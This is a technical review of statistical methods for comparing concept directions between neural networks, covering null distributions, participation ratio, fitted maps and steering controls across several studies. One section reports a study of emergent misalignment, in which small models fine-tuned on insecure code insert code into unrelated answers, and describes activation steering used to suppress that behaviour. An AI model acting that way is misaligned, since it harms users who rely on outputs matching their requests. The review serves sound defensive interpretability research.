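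A large penalty reduces the effect of noise but makes collapse worse. Suppose two networks of 4,096 units have perfectly matched axes, and the variance of the i-th axis is proportional to 1/i in both. With almost no penalty, W is a rotation, and the chance squared cosine for the top axis is 1/4,096. The formula gives 0.61 when the penalty is very large, because W is then proportional to XᵀY. A rotation cannot collapse directions, because it preserves the angles between them. But if the random source directions follow the source's covariance, a rotation that aligns the dominant axes still produces the covariance-matched chance level of about 1/√PR.

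Four controls separate these explanations:

- Held-out anchors test whether the map works on inputs it was not fitted to.
- Shuffled anchor pairs test whether the correspondence between the two networks matters.
- Random source directions sent through the same map measure collapse.
- Random directions in the target, with the same length as the mapped one, test whether any push of that size has the same effect.

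Random target directions cannot replace random source directions, because a collapsed map sends almost every source direction close to the target's dominant axes, and random target directions seldom lie there.

### A rotation that scored below shuffled pairs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, mapped whole activations instead of concept directions. They paired five larger "teacher" language models with four smaller "students". When the teacher got a question right and the student got it wrong, they blended the teacher's mapped activation into the student's. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

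Each map's score was R², the share of the variance in the student's activations that the map explains, measured on held-out questions. A map that always predicts the average activation scores 0.

| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Ridge with shuffled pairs | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Rotation | −0.56 | −1.29 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a general linear map relates the networks but a rotation does not. Their comparison doesn't support the second claim, because their rotation had no scale factor or offset and so couldn't shrink poor predictions towards the average. If two centred representations have the same total variance, an unrelated rotation gives R² = −1, while a ridge map fitted to noise can give a much higher R² by shrinking its predictions. In that idealised case, −0.56 is better than chance for a rotation, and rescaling the output would raise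 it to about 0.05. The GSM8K value is below −1, so differences in scale or average activation probably contributed. The appropriate baseline is a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

The intervention corrected 14 to 50 per cent of the selected answers on TruthfulQA and 8.5 to 43 per cent on GSM8K, depending on the pair. Each rate is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths. The rates count only questions that the student had got wrong, so any disturbance that changes answers can produce some corrections, while any new errors on other questions are not counted. The shuffled pairs tested the fit of the map, not the intervention. R² had almost no correlation with the correction rate (−0.07), so a good fit did not predict successful steering.

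Testing a map on held-out anchors from the same dataset can also overstate how well it generalizes. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.8 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K had an average of −1.7 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces, but an offset that suits only one of the two sets of questions could also produce such low values. Whatever the cause, a map that works on one kind of text may fail for a concept that appears mainly in another.

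### Emergent misalignment across four small models

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models of one to three billion parameters on the same insecure code. The models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed took the difference in mean activations between the fine-tuned and original versions, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned model's activations as it ran. This reduced the number of answers containing code by between 21 and 51 out of 115.

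Syed then used ridge regression to map each direction into the other three models. Six of the twelve transfers worked, with reductions of 13 to 46 answers. The largest was from Qwen to Llama, where the count fell from 79 to 33. But in all six, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction, which was Syed's threshold for failure. Syed concludes that the mapped directions influence behaviour but are not specific.

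The controls suggest that this failure has a simpler reason, the length of the mapped vector. Random directions changed the count in Qwen by no more than 2 when Syed scaled them to the length of Qwen's own direction, but reduced it by more than 21 when Syed scaled them to the length of the direction mapped from Gemma. The target model, layer and prompts were the same, so the mapped vector was probably much longer, and a vector that long may disrupt the unwanted behaviour whatever its direction. Ridge regression does not preserve length, so the mapped vector needs rescaling before its effect can be compared with that of the target model's own direction.

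Syed also tested whether the mapped directions could distinguish the fine-tuned activations from the original ones. Accuracy was between 72 and 93 per cent for eleven of the twelve transfers and 23 per cent for the other. Syed took the directions, the anchors and the test data from the same 115 prompts, so these results are little evidence of accuracy on new inputs. Some are also very uncertain. The transfer from Llama to Gemma scored 93 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 8 to 97.

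### Safety directions in image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, avoided both problems. They computed a direction from unsafe to safe text in a language model, using 1,000 pairs of prompts that differed only in the unsafe element. The anchors were 27,000 harmless captions and other texts. They set aside a tenth of these for choosing the penalty and another tenth for testing the map. No unsafe example from the target entered the fit, so the map could not simply reproduce the target's own safety direction. They also rescaled every mapped direction to suit the typical size of the target's activations.

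They then added the direction to the activations of the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. The transfer is between two text-processing networks, even though the output is an image. The table shows the share of images from 4,703 prompts that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source of the direction.

| Generator | No steering | Random vector | Target's own direction | Mapped by ridge | Mapped by rotation |
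|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.307 | 0.281 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.038 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.096 | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.384 | 0.222 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.304 | 0.171 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

The evidence is clearest in the two Flux generators, where a random vector did almost nothing. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector achieved 76 and 67 per cent of the reduction that the ridge-mapped direction achieved, and both of these transfers would fail Syed's test.

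The rotation suppressed more unsafe images than the target's own direction did. In Z-Image-Turbo, it also raised the distance between generated images and a set of safe reference images (FID, lower is better) from 31.7 to 73.5. The images also matched their captions less well. Some of the drop in unsafe content may therefore come from a general loss of content, so the larger drop is not evidence of a more accurate transfer.

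The ridge-mapped direction had nearly the same effect as the native one on both safety and image quality. In Flux1-Schnell, for example, their FID scores were 35.5 and 35.3. The two directions should have similar effects if the map recovered the native direction, but also if it sent most source directions towards an axis on which the native direction happens to lie. Sending a random source direction through the same map would distinguish these explanations, but Poppi and colleagues report no such test.

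### Reasoning directions through a low-rank map

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose the "Master Key Hypothesis", that capabilities correspond to directions in a low-dimensional subspace and that linear maps can carry these directions between models. In one experiment, they asked a model the same questions twice, instructing it once to reason step by step and once to give only the answer. They used the difference in activations as a reasoning direction.

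They had far fewer anchors than units, so they first reduced each network's activations to the k leading singular directions, with k no larger than the number of anchors, and fitted a k × k least-squares map between them. This limits how much noise the map can fit, particularly when k is well below the number of anchors. But it also maps every source direction into the same k-dimensional subspace of the target. If k is 20 and the map scales these dimensions equally, a random source direction has a typical cosine of 0.22 with any target direction in that subspace. If the map scales them unequally, the typical cosine is higher for the target axes it stretches most.

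The reasoning direction from Qwen1.5-14B raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B on a set of mathematics problems from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent, although the prompt still asked for only the answer. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step gave 17.9 per cent. A second experiment used the difference between a base model and its further-trained version as the direction. Carrying this direction from Qwen3-4B to the base version of Qwen3-14B raised accuracy on another mathematics test from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent. The further-trained version of Qwen3-14B scored 67.8 per cent.

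Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the directions and maps on questions separate from the test set. They mainly compared the intervention with prompting and further training. These comparisons show that the intervention is useful, but not that the result depends on the particular source direction. In the first experiment, for instance, an intervention that only stopped the model from answering immediately could let it use reasoning it is already capable of. Sending random source directions through the same low-rank map would test whether the particular direction matters.

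### Held-out words in Jacobian space

Murphy and Brostow ran the most thorough controls. Their directions come from the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect the network's final activations, averaged over many texts. Write J for this average matrix of derivatives and u_t for the output weights of word t. The vector

v_t = Jᵀu_t

is then the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, for small changes. It describes how the network uses its activations, while a difference of means describes how the activations vary with the input.

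One study fitted maps between 56 pairs of language models from different families, using 6,000 words, and tested them on 300 other words that shared no stem with the first set. At the middle layers, adding a rotated vector to the target model made the vector's word the most favoured of 2,500 candidates in 95.5 per cent of tests. The figure was 91.7 per cent for vectors mapped by ridge regression and 98.2 per cent for the target's own vectors. This result rules out a severe collapse, because a map that sent most words towards one axis would promote the same few words every time.

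Murphy and Brostow also measured how steering towards one word affects others. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across 2,499 other words, the shifts produced by the rotated vector and by the target network's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.85 for ridge and no higher than zero for rotations fitted on shuffled words. A rotation that also adjusted the scale of each axis, using each network's own covariance, reached 0.84, so most of ridge's advantage comes from rescaling axes. These results are evidence against the claim that independently trained models are not related by a rotation. Scale and offset hurt the rotation in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, but they don't affect these results because Murphy and Brostow centre the vectors and steer with all of them at the same length.

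Transfer was weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated word vector raised the relative score of its class by 3.10 (in natural-log units), compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation and 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. Two-thirds of the rise also appeared in closely related classes. When this common part was removed, the intended class scored higher than all its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, against 29 per cent by chance. Most of the transferred effect therefore reflected a broad category, and a smaller part was specific to the class.

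Murphy and Brostow tested where the shared structure comes from. They rotated a language model's word vectors into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to change the object it reported seeing. This worked in 87 per cent of tests. They then replaced the language model's vectors with GloVe vectors, which have only 300 dimensions and are computed from how often words occur near each other in text. The GloVe vectors worked in 51 per cent of tests, compared with 74 per cent for the language model's vectors when the rotation was limited to 300 dimensions. Much of the effect can therefore be obtained from word statistics alone.

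| Study | Held-out anchors | Shuffled pairs | Random source direction through the map | Random direction in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for the fit only | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Syed | No | No | No | Yes, same length |
| Poppi and colleagues | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes, length unspecified |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Separate test questions | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
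| Murphy and Brostow | Yes | Yes | Other held-out words instead | Yes, same length |

### What steering adds to a cosine

The cosine between the mapped direction and the target's native direction depends on how well researchers can estimate the native one. It also cannot show whether the target uses either direction. Steering tests this directly and needs no labelled examples of the concept in the target.

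When a small vector δ is added to the activations, a behavioural score changes by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Successful steering therefore shows that the mapped direction has a component along g, but it does not constrain the other dimensions, of which there could be thousands. Greater strength can also make up for poor alignment, since a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to g has the same effect, to a first approximation, as a perfectly aligned vector 30 per cent as long. Comparing vectors at equal length reveals this difference, which is hidden when a study reports the best result over many strengths. Side effects provide a stricter test because each additional output has its own gradient, so agreement on 2,499 words constrains the direction far more than one successful answer does.

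Even if a direction has exactly the same effect in both networks, this doesn't show that they encode the concept identically. The direction may only trigger something the target network already does in its own way. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the reasoning direction from Gemma-2-9B raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 5.8 to 9.5 per cent. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step also helped little, giving 13.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that transfer can only bring out capabilities the target already has.

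Murphy and Brostow found a more direct sign that language models encode the same concept differently. When they steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the side effects in different models had a rank correlation of about 0.45, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 between the side effects of a rotated vector and those of the target's own vector. The rotated vector's side effects depend largely on the target, because the target's later layers process whichever vector is added. A transferred direction can therefore behave much like the native one even though the concept is connected to other words differently in the two networks.

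## Checks to run before comparing directions

The eight checks below apply to two directions already in the same coordinates, such as directions from two fine-tuned copies of one model. Most of the checks can be done with stored activations, without running the network again.

### 1. State the claim and the route

Researchers should write down their claim before computing any cosine, because the claim determines the null hypothesis. For example, "Both models represent urgency along the same direction" could mean any of three things, each of which needs a different null: that the directions overlap more than unrelated ones, that the overlap depends on the urgency labels, or that urgency is better preserved than other concepts.

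| Claim | Null | Errors the null misses |
|---|---|---|
| The directions share a small part of the ambient space | Isotropic random directions | Low effective dimensionality, which gives every pair at that position a high score |
| The directions overlap more than unrelated ones | Covariance-matched random directions | Real overlap, if concepts lie along low-variance axes; generic overlap |
| The overlap depends on the labels | The same fit on shuffled labels | Features that go with the label, such as prompt length; real overlap, if shuffled fits retain the concept |
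| The overlap is specific to this concept | Directions for other concepts, fitted the same way | A poor choice of other concepts |
| The directions are unusually separate | Lower tail of the covariance-matched null | Noisy estimates, which also lower cosines |
| Some layer or feature matches | The same search in every null run | Generic overlap shared by all candidates |
| A fitted map carries the concept across | Random source directions through the same map; shuffled anchors | Broad similarity between the networks |
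| Two whole representations are similar | Shuffled pairing of inputs | Shared categories, hubs or one dominant component |

Researchers should also choose the layer, the token position, the fitting method and the sign that would support the claim before comparing directions. A difference of means has a definite sign (urgent minus not urgent, for example), so usually only a positive cosine counts as support and the test is one-sided. If no result would count against the claim, researchers should treat the comparison as exploratory and test it on new data.

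### 2. Measure effective dimensionality

The participation ratio (PR) shows how wide the null distribution is likely to be. This check computes the PR for both networks from centred activations, at the layer and position where the directions were extracted. It uses the version of Chun and colleagues' estimator that corrects only for the limited number of inputs. Any interval should come from subsets of the inputs drawn without replacement instead of from bootstrapping.

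If the estimate of effective dimensionality keeps rising as inputs are added, more inputs are needed. An estimate that is too low overstates the overlap expected by chance, which makes a claim of overlap harder to support but a claim of unusual separation too easy to support.

### 3. Check the mean and the largest unit

A large shared mean raises every cosine between uncentred activations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick measurements of this mean, the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of inputs and the length of the mean activation divided by the average activation length. When all activations have similar lengths, the first is about the square of the second. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model it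 tested, across five families, which means the shared mean accounts for roughly 85 per cent of the average squared length. Centring the activations removes this mean. Differences of means need no centring, provided both classes use the same prompt format.

The next check is the largest unit's share of the total variance, s, because PR cannot exceed 1/s². Reblitz-Richardson flags any unit above 5 per cent. This threshold is cautious, since a unit with 5 per cent still allows a PR of 400, whereas one with 30 per cent limits PR to 11. The variance may come from attention sinks, which are tokens with extremely large activations, often at the start of a text, so the share is best recomputed without them. If one unit still dominates, the raw cosine mainly measures that unit, and the comparison needs another scaling or position.

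### 4. Predict the chance level

For two differences of means, the typical chance cosine is 1/√PR if the networks have equal covariances. If they differ, use the earlier formula with both covariances. About 5 per cent of random cosines are above 1.65 times this level. Rearranging gives the PR needed for a cosine c to stand out:

PR ≈ 2.7 / c².

Distinguishing a cosine of 0.3 from chance requires a participation ratio (PR) of about 30, and a cosine of 0.1 requires about 270. If the PR is far below the required value, it is better to change the position or prompt format before looking at any results. Linear probes have a different chance level, so the check for them is to refit with shuffled labels.

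The prediction also helps find mistakes in the code. If a simulated null is several times wider or narrower than predicted, the two calculations may centre or scale the activations differently. A very uneven spectrum can also cause a discrepancy.

### 5. Run a null that repeats the whole analysis

Each null run should repeat everything that produced the reported number, including the fit, the scaling and any choice of layer or feature. If the reported number is a maximum over layers, each run shuffles the labels once, refits the direction at every layer with those labels, and records the highest cosine. Gröger and colleagues apply the same rule to whole representations and trace it to an established statistical procedure called maxT.

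When both networks process the same inputs, what the test measures depends on how the labels are shuffled. Shuffling them separately for each network produces unrelated directions, which tests whether the overlap exceeds chance. Using the same shuffled labels for both networks tests whether the concept is better preserved than an arbitrary grouping of the inputs. Two identical networks would fail this second test despite matching perfectly, because their overlap is also 1 under every shuffle.

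The number of draws from a null sets the smallest possible p-value. Luo and colleagues required a steering direction to beat three nulls at the 1 per cent level, using Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. With 100 draws per null, the corrected value could not go below 3/101, or about 0.03, so no direction could have passed. They needed at least 299 draws per null and used 320.

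If the observed cosine falls within the null distribution, the report should say that the test found no overlap beyond chance and give the threshold. If the threshold is close to 1, the test can't show whether the directions overlap beyond chance.

### 6. Confirm a known match and the reliability of each direction

A failure to find overlap means little if the same test would miss a real relationship. Running the test on two directions known to be related checks for this. They should preferably be related about as strongly as the claim requires, because a near-perfect match is too easy to detect. If their overlap falls within the null distribution, as it did for some of OLMo's moral directions, the position is unsuitable for the test.

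Luo and colleagues recommend planting directions with known alignment and reporting the alignment at which the test detects them. One can construct such a direction as

v = c·u + √(1 − c²)·w,

where u is the real direction and w is a random unit vector perpendicular to it, drawn with the covariance of the activations. Adding realistic sampling error to both directions shows how often the test would detect a true cosine of c.

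The cosine between directions fitted separately on two halves of the examples measures how reliable the direction is. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) did this with 50 random splits for shifts in gene activity. Both halves used the same control average, so an error in that average would make them agree too well. For concept directions, splitting both classes avoids this shared error. Variants of one example should stay in the same half. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to cross-validation in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, keeping all versions of a patient's record in one fold.

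Each half has twice the error variance of the full data. If r is the cosine between halves, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full estimate:

ρ = 2r / (1 + r).

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) combines this with a formula for how noise weakens correlations. It holds approximately for cosines too, if the errors in the two directions are independent:

expected observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

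The last factor is the highest cosine to expect even if the true directions are identical. If it is 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.45 is close to perfect agreement.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes an alternative that subtracts an estimate of the noise variance instead of splitting the data. The equivalent for a difference of means Δ is

ρ ≈ 1 − (trΣₐ/nₐ + trΣ_b/n_b) / ‖Δ‖²,

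where Σₐ and Σ_b are the covariances within the two classes and nₐ and n_b the numbers of independent examples. A large disagreement with the split-half result suggests that the examples are not independent.

If reliability is low, adding examples or using a difference of means instead of probe weights can raise it. Dividing the observed cosine by a very small reliability factor would only magnify the cosine's error. High split-half agreement shows that sampling error is small, but not that a different set of prompts would give the same direction. Testing that requires fitting the direction again on new prompts.

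### 7. Repeat under another scaling and at another position

When standardising two fine-tuned models, the activations of both should be divided by the same set of standard deviations, such as the base model's. A difference of means is then divided by these values too, but probe weights must be multiplied by them to keep the classifier's score w·x unchanged. The null distribution must also be recomputed in the new coordinates.

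Choose the second position before seeing its cosine, and repeat the checks there, starting with measuring PR. If only one position gives a significant result, the null distribution at the other may be too wide. If two scalings at the same position give opposite results despite adequate power, the conclusion depends on how much weight the high-variance units get. Report both results and leave the claim undecided.

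### 8. Report the result with its null

The report of each comparison should include the raw cosine, the null's 95th percentile, the cosine's excess over that percentile, and the PR and number of inputs for both networks. It should also give the p-value, the number of null runs, the split-half agreement, and the number of layers, positions and concepts tried. Gröger and colleagues recommend giving a p-value or null percentile alongside their calibrated score, because the score depends on the chosen significance level. They also correct for multiple testing when comparing many pairs of models.

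A report of a negative result should include the smallest effect the test could have detected. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating this limit in the same sentence as the result, but the example in that checklist is misleading. It describes no detectable coupling above a cosine of 0.10, but 0.10 was the observed value. The null's 95th percentile was 0.41, so the test would also have missed a relationship with an observed cosine of 0.3.

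The closest things to reporting guidelines are checklists in individual papers. Reblitz-Richardson's covers PR, positive controls and outlier units, while Luo and colleagues' six-step protocol covers steering experiments. Both papers come with code and data. Luo and colleagues' scripts recompute the alignment of their random directions in under a minute without a graphics card. For whole representations, Gröger and colleagues have released their calibration code, and the ReSi benchmark includes implementations of 24 similarity measures. Anyone using an existing implementation of a score still has to choose the right null for their claim.

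### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers fine-tune two copies of one base model with 4,096 units per layer, model A on medical questions and model B on legal ones. They claim that medical urgency in A and legal urgency in B lie along related directions. In each model, they take the difference in means between urgent and non-urgent prompts, using 600 prompts and a layer fixed in advance. At the control token that ends the prompt, the cosine between the two differences is 0.35. For random isotropic directions, that would be 22 standard deviations from zero.

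The corrected participation ratio is 12 in both models. No unit accounts for more than 2 per cent of the variance, and the shared mean cancels in the differences. The formula with both covariances gives a typical chance cosine of 0.29, the same as 1/√12, so the models' dominant axes coincide. The researchers then shuffle the labels separately in the two models, refit both directions, and repeat this 999 times. If the variance is spread evenly over 12 dimensions, the 95th percentile of the null distribution is 0.48, and about 12 per cent of the shuffled cosines are at least 0.35.

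Split-half cosines are 0.70 in A and 0.60 in B. These give reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.75, so noise should reduce a true cosine to about 0.79 times its value. The expected observed cosine reaches the threshold of 0.48 only if the true cosine is at least about 0.60, so the test can't distinguish a moderate relationship from chance at this position.

The researchers had chosen a second position, the last token of the request, where PR is 60 in both models. The table shows two possible outcomes, assuming the reliabilities are the same there.

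| | First position | Second position, cosine stays at 0.35 | Second position, cosine falls to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Typical chance cosine | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 95th percentile of null | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Share of null at least as high | 12% | 0.3% | 18% |
| True cosine needed to reach the threshold | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Verdict | Inconclusive | Overlap beyond chance | No overlap detected |

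If the cosine stays at 0.35, three of 999 shuffled runs might equal or exceed it, giving a p-value of 0.004, or 0.008 after doubling for the two positions. The result would also remain significant after a search over ten layers with similar PR, since the threshold for the best of ten is at most about 0.33. The directions are related at the second position, but the result at the first is still inconclusive.

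If the cosine falls to 0.12, the test detects no relationship, even though it is sensitive enough to detect fairly modest ones. A true cosine of 0.45 would have given about 0.35, so the result is evidence against a relationship that strong. Chance is then enough to explain the 0.35 at the first position.

Even the favourable outcome does not show that urgency is preserved better than other distinctions. Suppose the researchers fit 20 other contrasts the same way, such as polite against blunt requests, and the cosines between the medical and legal versions of each are mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The overlap for urgency would then be typical, and would probably reflect what the two models inherited from their base model.

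### When a fitted map is needed

For separately trained networks, the claim also depends on the map between their representation spaces. The anchors must not include any of the examples that define the concept. If the map fails on held-out anchors, the cosines computed through it are not interpretable.

Because a ridge map can collapse directions, the PRs of the two networks are no longer enough to predict chance overlap. Let W be the map, Σ₁ the covariance of the source and Σ₂ that of the target. Random source directions then have covariance WᵀΣ₁W after mapping. The typical chance cosine becomes

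√[tr(WᵀΣ₁WΣ₂) / (tr(WᵀΣ₁W) · trΣ₂)].

The null consists of source directions fitted on shuffled labels and sent through the same map. A separate run uses shuffled anchors. If the researchers chose the penalty or the layers by looking at the cosine, every null run must repeat that selection procedure.

The known match should be a concept that the anchors do not include. The reliability of the comparison depends on the map as well as on the two directions. The map's contribution can be measured by fitting one map on each half of the anchors, carrying the same source direction through both, and taking the cosine between the results. If the cosine is low, the map needs more anchors. A high cosine does not establish that the map is sound, because two collapsed maps would also agree.

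Any rescaling has to be done before the map is fitted. The report should also state the number of anchors, the penalty used in fitting the map, and how well the map fits held-out anchors. For steering experiments, it should include the length of the mapped vector.

### Choices still in dispute

**Thresholds for PR.** Reblitz-Richardson originally rejected positions with a PR below 30. This limit worked badly with few inputs, because with 64 inputs the true PR would have to be about 56 for an uncorrected estimate to reach 30. The later checklist compares PR with the maximum possible for the sample, the value after shuffling each column, and the PR at other positions in the same texts. But the column-shuffled value depends on the choice of coordinates, and GPT-OSS passed the positive control even though its PR was only 8 per cent of that value.

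The threshold should depend on the size of the effect a study needs to detect. By the formula above, a threshold of 30 is about right for a cosine of 0.3, too low for 0.1 and unnecessarily strict for 0.6. Researchers should still use the positive control to decide whether the position is usable.

**Standardising or removing outlier units.** Standardising gives low-variance units, which may be irrelevant, as much weight as the rest. Removing units that each account for more than 5 per cent of the variance discards any part of the concept stored in them. Both methods depend on which axes count as units. Reblitz-Richardson prefers standardising, uses removal as a check, and changes the position when the two methods give different results.

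**Whitening.** *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes work that used both standardising and whitening to correct cosines between text embeddings. Whitening to 100 components lowers the typical chance cosine to 0.10, but it spreads sampling error equally over all of them. Components unrelated to the concept then add only noise, so split-half agreement falls as more of them are included. Whitening is most defensible when the number of components is fixed in advance and the whitening is computed on different inputs from those that define the directions.

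A network's behaviour cannot determine which scaling is correct, since later weights can compensate for any of them. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* proposes measuring a change in activations by its effect on the output probabilities. For a small change δ, the effect (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G is a matrix computed from the network. Predictions from this formula closely matched the measured effects in 99 tests on 11 models. One could define a cosine between directions as

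uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv),

which does not depend on the choice of coordinates if u and v are changes in activations. But G varies with the prompt, so researchers would have to choose which prompts to average over. The new cosine would also need its own null, since a few directions may dominate G just as they dominate a covariance.

Beating a permissive null supports only a broad claim. In the Qwen3-14B experiment by Luo and colleagues, random directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the real direction had on average 73 per cent of its effect. That was enough to exceed the 95th percentile for isotropic directions, so beating isotropic directions does not single out the real one. A strict null can leave a test with too little power to detect a real effect, as the random-sign directions in the same experiment showed.

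No single null avoids both false positives and missed relationships. It is reasonable to choose in advance the null that matches the claim, report a more permissive and a stricter null beside it, and use planted directions to measure what each could detect. Suppose the result passes the chosen null but fails the stricter one. If the stricter null could have detected a planted relationship of the claimed size, the claim should be narrowed. If it could not, the failure is not evidence against the claim.
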